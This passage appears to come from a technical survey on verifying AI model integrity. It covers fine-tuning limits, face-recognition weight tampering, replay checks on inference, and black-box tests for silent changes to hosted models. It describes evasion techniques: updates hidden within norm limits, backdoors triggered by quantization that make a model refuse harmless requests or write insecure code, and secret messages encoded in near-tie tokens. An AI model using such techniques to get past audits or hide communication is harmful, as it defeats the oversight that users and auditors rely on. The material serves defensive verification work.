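The auditor or customer declares the policy, but usually needs advice on what normal fine-tuning looks like. Shang and Chen recommend running the planned fine-tuning several times and measuring the updates. They suggest setting the norm limit at two to three times the observed size. They also suggest setting the rank limit to the adapter's rank, or to twice the expected rank if the method is uncertain. The sparsity limit should equal the number of weights the method is supposed to change, plus a small margin for numerical effects.

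These margins prevent false alarms but leave room for an attacker. Suppose an honest update has a Frobenius norm of 1 and the limit is 3. A service could add a malicious update at right angles to the honest one, with a norm of √(3² − 1²) ≈ 2.8, without exceeding the limit. If the policy permits full fine-tuning of a layer, the sparsity limit equals the number of weights in that layer, so it doesn't restrict changes to that layer.

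If the service that does the fine-tuning also supplies the reference runs, it can use unusually aggressive training in them to justify a loose limit. The guarantee depends on the judgement of whoever decides what is acceptable, as it does with the evaluator in property-based attestation. Customers could run the reference fine-tunings themselves, but many pay a service because they can't do this work.

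### A detector for manipulated face recognition

Another approach is to accept that the weights have changed and look for signs of a particular attack. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) do this in *WIP* for face recognition networks, which turn each photograph into a list of numbers and use the distance between two lists to determine whether the photographs show the same person.

The attack, called Weight Surgery, edits only the network's last layer. It can "merge" two people, so that a border system accepts one as the other, or "shatter" a person, so that the system no longer matches two photographs of that person. Accuracy on everyone else hardly changes if the attacker targets few people. When Khan and colleagues merged 40 pairs of people in one model, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.8%, which an operator would probably notice.

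A hash is of little use if an outside company was supposed to fine-tune the last layer, and a rank or sparsity limit may not help either. Suppose the last layer receives the numbers (1, 2) for one person and (3, 2) for another, and passes both on unchanged. Setting one weight to zero makes the layer ignore the first number, so both people come out as (0, 2). This update has rank 1 and changes only one weight, so only a norm limit could exclude it.

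Khan and colleagues instead compare the last layer with an earlier layer that the attack leaves alone. They start with 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, and fit a bell curve to the distances of each type at each layer. For a new pair, they calculate

R = p(different) / (p(same) + p(different))

where each p is the height of the corresponding curve at the new pair's distance. R is near 1 if the layer treats the photographs as showing different people and near 0 if it treats them as showing the same person. The detector raises an alarm when the two layers' values of R differ by more than a threshold. For two merged people, R might be 0.99 at the earlier layer and 0.02 at the last, a difference of 0.97. For an ordinary pair, the values might be 0.99 and 0.98.

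Khan and colleagues chose a target false positive rate, used only benign pairs to find the threshold that gave it, and then measured the detection rate on attacked models.

| False positive rate | Detection rate for merged people |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.6% |
| 0.0001 | 92.5% |
| 0.000016 | 88.9% |

These figures come from 1,000 models, each with one merged pair of people. On another 1,000 models, each with four shattered people, the detection rate was 92.0% at a false positive rate of 0.001. Shattering is harder to detect because it separates some photographs of a person only slightly.

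"Benign" here means pairs of photographs that the attack did not target. Khan and colleagues did not test the detector on honestly fine-tuned models. Their false positive rate is therefore per pair of photographs and does not show how often the detector would mistake an approved update for an attack. Honest fine-tuning of the last layer also changes that layer's output for faces, while the earlier layer stays the same, so their results could disagree more often without an attack. The operator could use the updated model's results on benign pairs to set a new threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

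Because attacks are rare, most alarms could still be false, as in Axelsson's example. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.0001, a border system that compares 100,000 pairs a day would raise about 10 false alarms daily.

The detector's main advantage over a hash or a limit on the update is that it needs no clean copy of the model. But it works only if the attacker doesn't change the earlier layer, and it has trouble with people who look alike, whom that layer may already confuse.

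### Four definitions of integrity

The checks on weights and answers use four definitions of integrity, listed roughly from strict to loose. The order is rough because an innocent rounding difference can satisfy the second definition but break a rank limit under the third.

1. Identical bytes. This lets through any harm that was already in the model when its owner recorded the hash, and any change outside the files that the hash covers, such as an edited system prompt.
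2. Equality within a numerical tolerance. This accepts rounding differences, but also edits below the detection floor and larger ones that an attacker has designed to escape the particular statistic.
3. Membership of a permitted class. This lets through every update within the limits, whatever its purpose, including a backdoored adapter of the permitted rank.
4. Preservation of a tested behaviour. This accepts changes of any size or form as long as the test results stay acceptable. It lets through a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the tests, or a merger of two people whose photographs the testers did not compare.

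## Replaying a model's outputs to check how they were computed

A bank that has approved a fine-tuned model still needs evidence that the cloud company is running it and not, for example, a cheaper 4-bit version. Companies also want to check their own servers, where a bug can go unnoticed for weeks, as one did at Anthropic in 2025. Servers running the same model often give different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. A checker with a copy of the weights therefore can't conclude that something is wrong just because that copy answers a prompt differently.

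### Why honest runs differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server then picks a token at random, favouring those with high logits. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the server always picks the token with the highest logit, so identical logits give identical text.

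The logits themselves can vary because each one depends on sums of thousands of numbers, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company, attributes the variation in a model's answers mainly to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the answers seem to them to vary at random. The post rejects the common explanation that the variation arises because graphics processors add up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order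 they finish. The same matrix multiplication gave identical bits 1,000 times in a row on one chip, and a language model's answer normally doesn't depend on which calculation finishes first.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

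Results also vary with hardware, because different chips add numbers in different orders. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, can vary for another reason. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch, since an expert may have limited capacity.

Small differences can grow large in models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size and the number and type of chips shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, even with greedy decoding. An operator who saw such a change could easily suspect a bug or an attack.

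### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", to tolerate this noise. It relies on a sampling method that many servers use. The server draws a random number for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit, then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, only a difference in logits can lead them to different tokens.

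1. The provider answers a prompt with the agreed model, settings and seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position. Because each position follows the provider's own earlier tokens, an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer again.
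3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token it would have picked.
4. The verifier scores how far the provider's token falls short of its own.
5. It averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The score in step 4 is

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

where v is the verifier's token, p is the provider's token, ℓ stands for the verifier's logits, g for the shared random numbers and T for the temperature. If both picked the same token, δ is zero. Here are two positions at which they disagree, with a temperature of 1:

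| Position | Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier's: "large" | 8.20 | 0.31 | 8.51 | |
| 1 | Provider's: "big" | 7.60 | 0.89 | 8.49 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Verifier's: "river" | 9.00 | 0.40 | 9.40 | |
| 2 | Provider's: "lake" | 6.10 | 0.20 | 6.30 | 3.10 |

*All numbers are invented.*

At position 1 the two words almost tie, so a rounding difference of just over 0.02 would be enough to explain the provider's choice. At position 2 the provider's logits would have to differ from the verifier's by more than 3, which rounding rarely causes. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, honestly, about 1 token in 10,000 scored above 1.9. A single large gap is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to look at averages. If the other 98 tokens in a batch of 100 matched, these two would bring the average to 0.031. The average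 for a 4-bit version of Llama was 0.04, so one token with a large gap in a short answer could make an honest provider look almost as bad as one running the 4-bit version.

Servers usually exclude improbable tokens before choosing one. If the provider chose a token that the verifier would have excluded, that token's score is infinite, so the verifier caps every score. To set the cap and the threshold, the verifier runs the agreed model on trusted machines and records how much the scores vary.

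A verifier without the seed can still measure cross-entropy, which is how improbable the trusted model finds the provider's tokens on average. Detecting faults such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as it does with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat the check. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average cross-entropy equalled that of the genuine one. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked because it requires the provider to match particular tokens, not just an average.

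### What it detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in nine main configurations. The reference was one NVIDIA H200 chip running vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Four other configurations were also honest, but they used older A100 chips, divided the work among four chips, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the model's stored record of the text so far), a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, and the recorded totals range from about 380,000 to 810,000 tokens.

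Karvonen and colleagues report that the provider and verifier picked the same token over 98% of the time, and about 99% of the time for the two smaller models in every honest configuration. But 4-bit versions also matched on 92% or 93% of tokens, so most of a quantized model's tokens contain no direct evidence of quantization.

With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from honest ones with an AUC above 0.999. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated the AUC using only false positive rates below 1%, to exclude thresholds with more false alarms than an operator would accept. They scaled this stricter score so that 0.5 still means chance. The table gives it for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

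| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

These batches contain tokens drawn at random from many answers. Neighbouring tokens in one answer are more alike, so a single answer of 300 tokens may be weaker evidence than the table suggests. The false positive rate is per batch.

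### When honest hardware varies too much

Token-DiFR did detect the temperature change when the verifier and the provider used the same chips and software. It failed in the table because the threshold there had to allow for several honest setups at once. For the two smaller models, this pooling made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest setups scored worse than some faulty ones:

| Configuration | Matching tokens | Average score | Score that 1 token in 1,000 exceeds |
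|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: one H200 (reference) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Honest: four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Honest: four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Honest: one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Honest: one H200, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| Fault: temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Fault: 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| Fault: 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 |

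*Scores leave out tokens that the verifier would have excluded.*

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of the main pool for this model because its scores were at least as large as those from an 8-bit cache. When they included it, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect, but 4-bit weights and wrong seeds did not. They argue that users must decide whether to accept such a difference between two programs as noise or flag it as a deviation.

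The decision was also less clear-cut than it sounds, since the single A100 stayed in the pool even though its average score equalled the 8-bit cache's. The share of tokens that the verifier would have excluded probably still separates the two. It was 0.11% for the A100 and 0.40% for the 8-bit cache.

Averaging the scores differently can catch some of the missed faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the server choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The ordinary average missed this bug in the pooled setting, but an average of only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Cross-entropy detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed. Karvonen and colleagues suggest running several detectors side by side, which improves detection but gives honest servers more chances to trigger a false alarm.

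They also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The verifier can introduce a small fault on purpose, such as an 8-bit cache, and accept any difference up to the size that fault produces, instead of collecting every honest setup. This is graded integrity again, and any tampering that changes the output less than the chosen fault will pass.

### An audit of five public services

At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so anyone with the weights can test a public service. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq advertised the full 16-bit model and Silicon Flow an 8-bit version, and each company's score was close to that of the version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher.

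Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to use an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An alarm about them would therefore have had at least a partly innocent cause. A score that looks honest also proves little about other requests, because a dishonest company could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper model for the rest.

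### Comparing internal values

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to the logits. These differ slightly even when the output token is the same, so every token provides evidence. For each checked token, the provider uses a random projection to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers, which it sends with the answer. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

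The provider has to modify its software and send extra data. Detecting an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 required about 0.3 bytes of extra data per token when the provider and the verifier both used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider ran the mixture-of-experts model on A100s and the verifier ran it on H200s.

The method also can't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write anything, run the genuine model over that text and send valid activations. A company would save no money this way, because it would still have to run the full model, but an attacker could use it to change what users read. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

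### Choosing a baseline of the same precision

So far, quantization has been the fault to detect, but many providers openly serve 4-bit models. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied Token-DiFR to Egashira and colleagues' attack, which takes effect only after quantization. The experiments covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour: refusing harmless requests, inserting chosen content and writing insecure code. With a full-precision baseline, the test flagged honest 4-bit models as well as the malicious ones.

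A score against a full-precision baseline includes the effect of quantization as well as any effect of tampering. Suppose that honest full-precision models score about 0.002, honest 4-bit models 0.050 and tampered 4-bit models 0.070 (invented figures). A threshold of 0.010 flags both 4-bit versions, whereas a threshold of 0.060, set using honest 4-bit runs, flags only the tampered one. Setting the threshold from honest runs at the same precision is called precision-matched calibration. In the experiments, it produced no false positives and still caught every malicious model.

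However, the three models and two formats make only six combinations. If each counts as one independent case, zero alarms in six cases would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of almost 40%. The verifier must also make the 4-bit baseline from weights it trusts, because quantizing the attacker's model would reproduce the malicious behaviour in the baseline.

The opposite error, missing a real substitution, is possible when the provider has promised full precision. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a different check, calibrated on 16-bit models, that reliably flagged 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models. But the 8-bit version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was so close to the original that the check caught it in only 4% of tests on code and 11% on mathematics, at a false positive rate of 1%.

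### Removing the tolerance

Any check that tolerates noise also lets an attacker make changes small enough to pass as noise. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the rounding errors of bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, are large enough to hide deliberately designed changes to a model's internal values. It recommends 32-bit numbers as a minimum for verification. Designing such a change while a user waits for an answer would be difficult, but that doesn't rule it out.

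An attacker can also exploit near ties like the one in the first row of the worked example. If either word would pass the check, a provider can encode a secret message in its choices across a series of near ties. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers this threat in agreements between rival countries to restrain AI development, where one side inspects the other's computations. A statistical test can limit how much information leaks this way but can't reduce it to zero.

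Cankaya's alternative is to record enough about each run for a verifier to reproduce it bit for bit. The record must include the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at every step. Most of these rarely change, and the batch size adds one whole number per step. When Cankaya held these conditions fixed, repeated runs of many models gave identical results without any special settings. The exceptions were some models quantized to whole-number formats, whose software added numbers in whatever order the calculations finished. Using different software for the same format removed the problem for one of these models.

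The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It exactly predicted all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values that an A100 produced when running one part of Qwen3-4B on a 4,000-token text. It failed on the H100 for one step with very short texts, where NVIDIA's software used a proprietary method that Cankaya had not modelled.

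This approach uses rounding as evidence of how the provider ran the model. If a provider reports a batch of four requests but secretly processes seven, the last digits of the results will often differ from those a batch of four would produce. The check can fail because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. While the model was processing the prompt, before it generated any output, batch size no longer affected the results above roughly 4,000 tokens.

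### Costs and conditions of exact replay

A verifier can replay a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 exchanges of average length a day would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 including the work of imitating the rounding. Checking 32,000 exchanges a day of 100,000 tokens each would take thousands of processors. As with quantized files, sampling works poorly against small changes. If an attacker had altered one answer in a million, the same 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding an altered answer.

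Another option is to make the results independent of batch size, as Thinking Machines did. The verifier then doesn't need a record of the batch size, but it also can't detect a false one. Thinking Machines' software took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard version, although the engineers had not put much effort into speed. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports hardly any slowdown from its own version.

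Exact methods are spreading to related problems. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes about an answer by recomputing it and checking whether the results are equal. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to outsourced fine-tuning, which is the bank's situation, and reports no false positives in 15,000 checks of honest runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact replay to a model's entire training. Anyone can recheck that training on several kinds of hardware, but the matrix multiplications ran several times slower than usual.

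An exact check is free of benign variation only while the record is complete. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, a major update to NVIDIA's mathematics software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. If a provider installed such an update and forgot to record it, every later check would fail, much as rebuilt quantized files fail to match when the compiler settings are unknown. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary wherever providers use different chips and software. The exact method suits cases where one party can require a provider to keep good records, while statistical tests suit customers comparing several companies.

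### Proving a hidden model's computation

Both approaches require the verifier to have the weights, which companies with closed models will not hand over. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that the company prove its computation. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, then commits to the logits it computes for each request. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals which requests the company must account for only after receiving the answers. The company then proves how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model, without revealing the weights. Honest rounding should produce a stable spread of small distances, while a cheaper model or coarser quantization should produce larger ones.

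Because the company proves only a few answers, the prototype slowed the service by about 1%. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a company cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects just 1% of the bad answers. Auditing about 3,000 requests would still expose the company with 95% probability. The example assumes that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test wrongly flagged 1 honest answer in 1,000, then 3,000 audited requests would produce about three alarms for an honest company and about six for the cheating one, which would be hard to tell apart.

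The scheme is meant to catch companies that cheat to save money or to bill for tokens they never produced, and it assumes they cheat on at least a tenth of requests. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who would use extra computation to serve a different model. An intruder who alters a few chosen answers falls outside both assumptions. The scheme also depends on the company to publish the commitment and produce the proofs.

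## Detecting changes in hosted models from outside

Most customers of an AI company can only send prompts to a model by name and read the answers. They don't have the trusted weights needed to replay an answer, and they can't see the company's records. If the answers look different from last month's, they have to work out whether the model has changed using only prompts and answers.

Companies offer model names that should always refer to the same version. OpenAI can point "gpt-4o" to a newer version at any time, whereas "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one dated snapshot. One of OpenAI's APIs also returns a short code, the system_fingerprint, with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that served the request, and that developers should treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

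### A fingerprint that keeps changing

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) checked whether this code is stable enough to identify a system. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed, and sent every request from the same US account. They collected 69,600 codes, or 11,600 for each name.

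| Model name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two randomly chosen answers carry the same code can't exceed the fraction of answers with the most common code. If a customer raised an alarm whenever a code differed from one recorded on an earlier day, at least 81% of comparisons would trigger it, even for the steadiest snapshot.

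The codes contain some information about the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to at the time. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. Since the requests never varied, the variation in codes must come from OpenAI's side, such as from the weights, the serving software or the chips.

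However, Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not measure whether the model's behaviour changed with them. OpenAI has not published the code's precise meaning, so two codes might stand for two groups of servers that give the same answers, or for two noticeably different models. A constant code would not have proved much either, because OpenAI decides what goes into it. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

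### Keeping a safety claim attached to a system

A report of a flaw in ordinary software lists the affected versions, so anyone can check whether their copy is affected. Ristea and Mavroudis want safety claims about AI to have the same property, which they call referential stability. A name is stable over a context, such as a period, a country or a group of users, if it always refers to the same configuration there. They call a safety claim "bound" if the name it uses is stable wherever people will rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise.

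Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and a second team measures 90% in June. The auditor may have made a mistake, the second team may have tested differently, or the company may have changed the model. If the company can change the model without changing its name, nobody can tell which explanation is right. The auditor's figure may have been correct in March, but nobody can find that version again to retest it. This can happen even if the company deceived no one. GPT-4o kept its name throughout an unannounced change in 2025, and after xAI's Grok produced harmful images, it remained unclear which version had produced them.

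If the definition were taken literally, every audit would stop applying whenever a company replaced a chip. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore count a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. The fingerprint study can't show how many of the 223 codes for gpt-4.1 correspond to materially different configurations. Finding out requires comparing the model's behavior under different codes.

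### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. It tests the null hypothesis that every possible answer to a prompt has the same probability in both sources. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a test checks only the distribution of answers, whereas their replay method checks particular tokens against a shared seed.

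The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the service writes "a dog sat down" and "a dog ran off". The trusted copy's two outputs match at three word positions, and the service's two outputs match at two. The four pairs with one output from each source match at 0.75 positions on average. The distance is 3 + 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 3.5.

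To judge whether a distance is large, a program can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the test rejects the null hypothesis. This keeps the false positive rate at about 5%, provided an honest service produces the same distribution as the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on computer code measurably changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so an auditor can notice a change without guessing its subject.

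In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by one company, and flagged 11. They treated both full-precision and 16-bit weights as acceptable and set the false positive rate at 1%. If all 31 endpoints had used acceptable weights, the test would have flagged about 0.3 of them on average, so chance doesn't explain the result.

Innocent differences between companies' software might explain some of it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the distance between copies of the same model can be large even at a reputable company, and concluded that such tests "cannot be fully trusted". In its experiments, the test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, so an auditor can't assume the 77.4% figure applies to another model.

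### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a trusted copy more fully. For each of 100 prompts, they request one answer from the service and generate 100 with the copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to lie, then calculate the position of the service's answer among the others:

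r = (number of copy's answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 answers score lower, 10 score the same and U is 0.5, then r is 0.35.

The null hypothesis is that the service and the copy give every answer with the same probability. If so, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test sorts the values of r from all n prompts and measures how far they are from being evenly spread:

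ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the values 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.39. The second set suggests that the service chooses less likely words than the copy would.

Zhu and colleagues imagined a company that sends only some requests to a quantized model, to make detection harder. They varied the share of requests sent to that model from none to all and averaged the detection rates.

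| Model | Average detection rate, 4-bit version | Average detection rate, 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.2% | 4.9% |

With the false positive rate set at 5%, the test was no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. The two-sample comparison also failed on both. On these prompts and answers of up to 30 tokens, the 8-bit models were too similar to the originals to distinguish. A customer who cares only about ordinary answers might accept that, but one who paid for full precision has no proof that the provider served an 8-bit model instead. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with detection rates of 86% to 90%.

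To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues ran unchanged models on a different type of chip from the one used for the trusted copy. The rank test flagged these models in 6% to 9% of trials and the two-sample comparison in 8% to 14%, both above the intended 5%. Formatting caused a larger error in the two-sample comparison, which flagged one company's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, shifting every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same service 19% of the time.

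The rank test works only for models whose weights the auditor can run, which excludes most of the best-known commercial ones.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and request a one-token reply with log-probabilities. The log-probabilities vary between requests because of numerical noise, so the null hypothesis is that their distribution has stayed the same.

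The test averages each token's log-probability over an earlier period and again over a later one, then averages the absolute differences across tokens. If one token's average went from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the result would be (0.12 + 0.10)/2 = 0.11. Shuffling the replies between the two periods shows whether noise alone could produce a value that large.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. Across these versions, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Changes from LoRA adapters were harder to detect because one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

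They then queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no list of real changes to check these against, so nobody knows how many were false alarms. At least one was probably harmless. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

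The study covered 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, but none of the 37 changes was at OpenAI. Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 fingerprint codes for that snapshot. Together, the results suggest that many new codes come with little or no change in output, although the two studies took place in different years and the first raised an alarm only for large shifts.

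Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI companies' models, returned log-probabilities. A company can also block one-token checks by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely reply. To find them, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose replies differ. The pictures that He, Zhang and Lee prepared for image classifiers worked partly the same way, but finding them required the model's weights.

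A low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive. If only two tokens matter and their logits differ by Δ, the probability of the first at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

When the tokens tie, Δ is 0 and each has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises the first logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability becomes 50.2%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, so the other reply almost never appears. For a prompt where one token was already far ahead, the same update has no visible effect.

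The null hypothesis is that the weights have not changed, and the simplest test rejects it if a reply appears in one period but not in the other. With too few samples, this test can flag an unchanged model. If two replies are equally likely and the auditor takes three later samples, all three will be the same a quarter of the time, which would raise a false alarm. With ten samples, the chance falls to 0.2%.

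For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues kept to three samples a day but combined up to five prompts. They counted a change only if the average difference from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. If all five prompts had two equally likely replies, an unchanged model would reach the threshold on about 1 day in 1,000. Real replies are less evenly balanced, so the true rate is unknown.

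Border inputs were found on 78% of 131 endpoints. Eight of the 53 endpoints in an earlier group appeared to change during 23 days of monitoring.

### Costs and false alarms

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost per year | Smallest change detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers, and a trusted copy or earlier answers | $146 | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Set at 1% or 5%; 8–14% on different chips |
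| Rank test | Answers, and weights to run locally | Not reported; 100 requests per check | One pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | Set at 5%; 6–9% on different chips |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown on live services |
| Border inputs | Answers | $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 | Unknown on live services |

*Costs are at GPT-4.1 prices. The figure for border inputs pays for a complete check every hour. The other two pay for one reply per prompt every hour, so a complete test takes many hours to collect. A single audit with Model Equality Testing cost less than $1.*

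Cheap tests can be run often, which makes false positives a bigger problem. An hourly check with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint. The log-probability study found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year, so only about 1% of all alarms would be real. The study therefore counted a change only when the difference between one day's replies and the next exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. A threshold that high also misses some of the small changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

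### Noticing every change or only large ones

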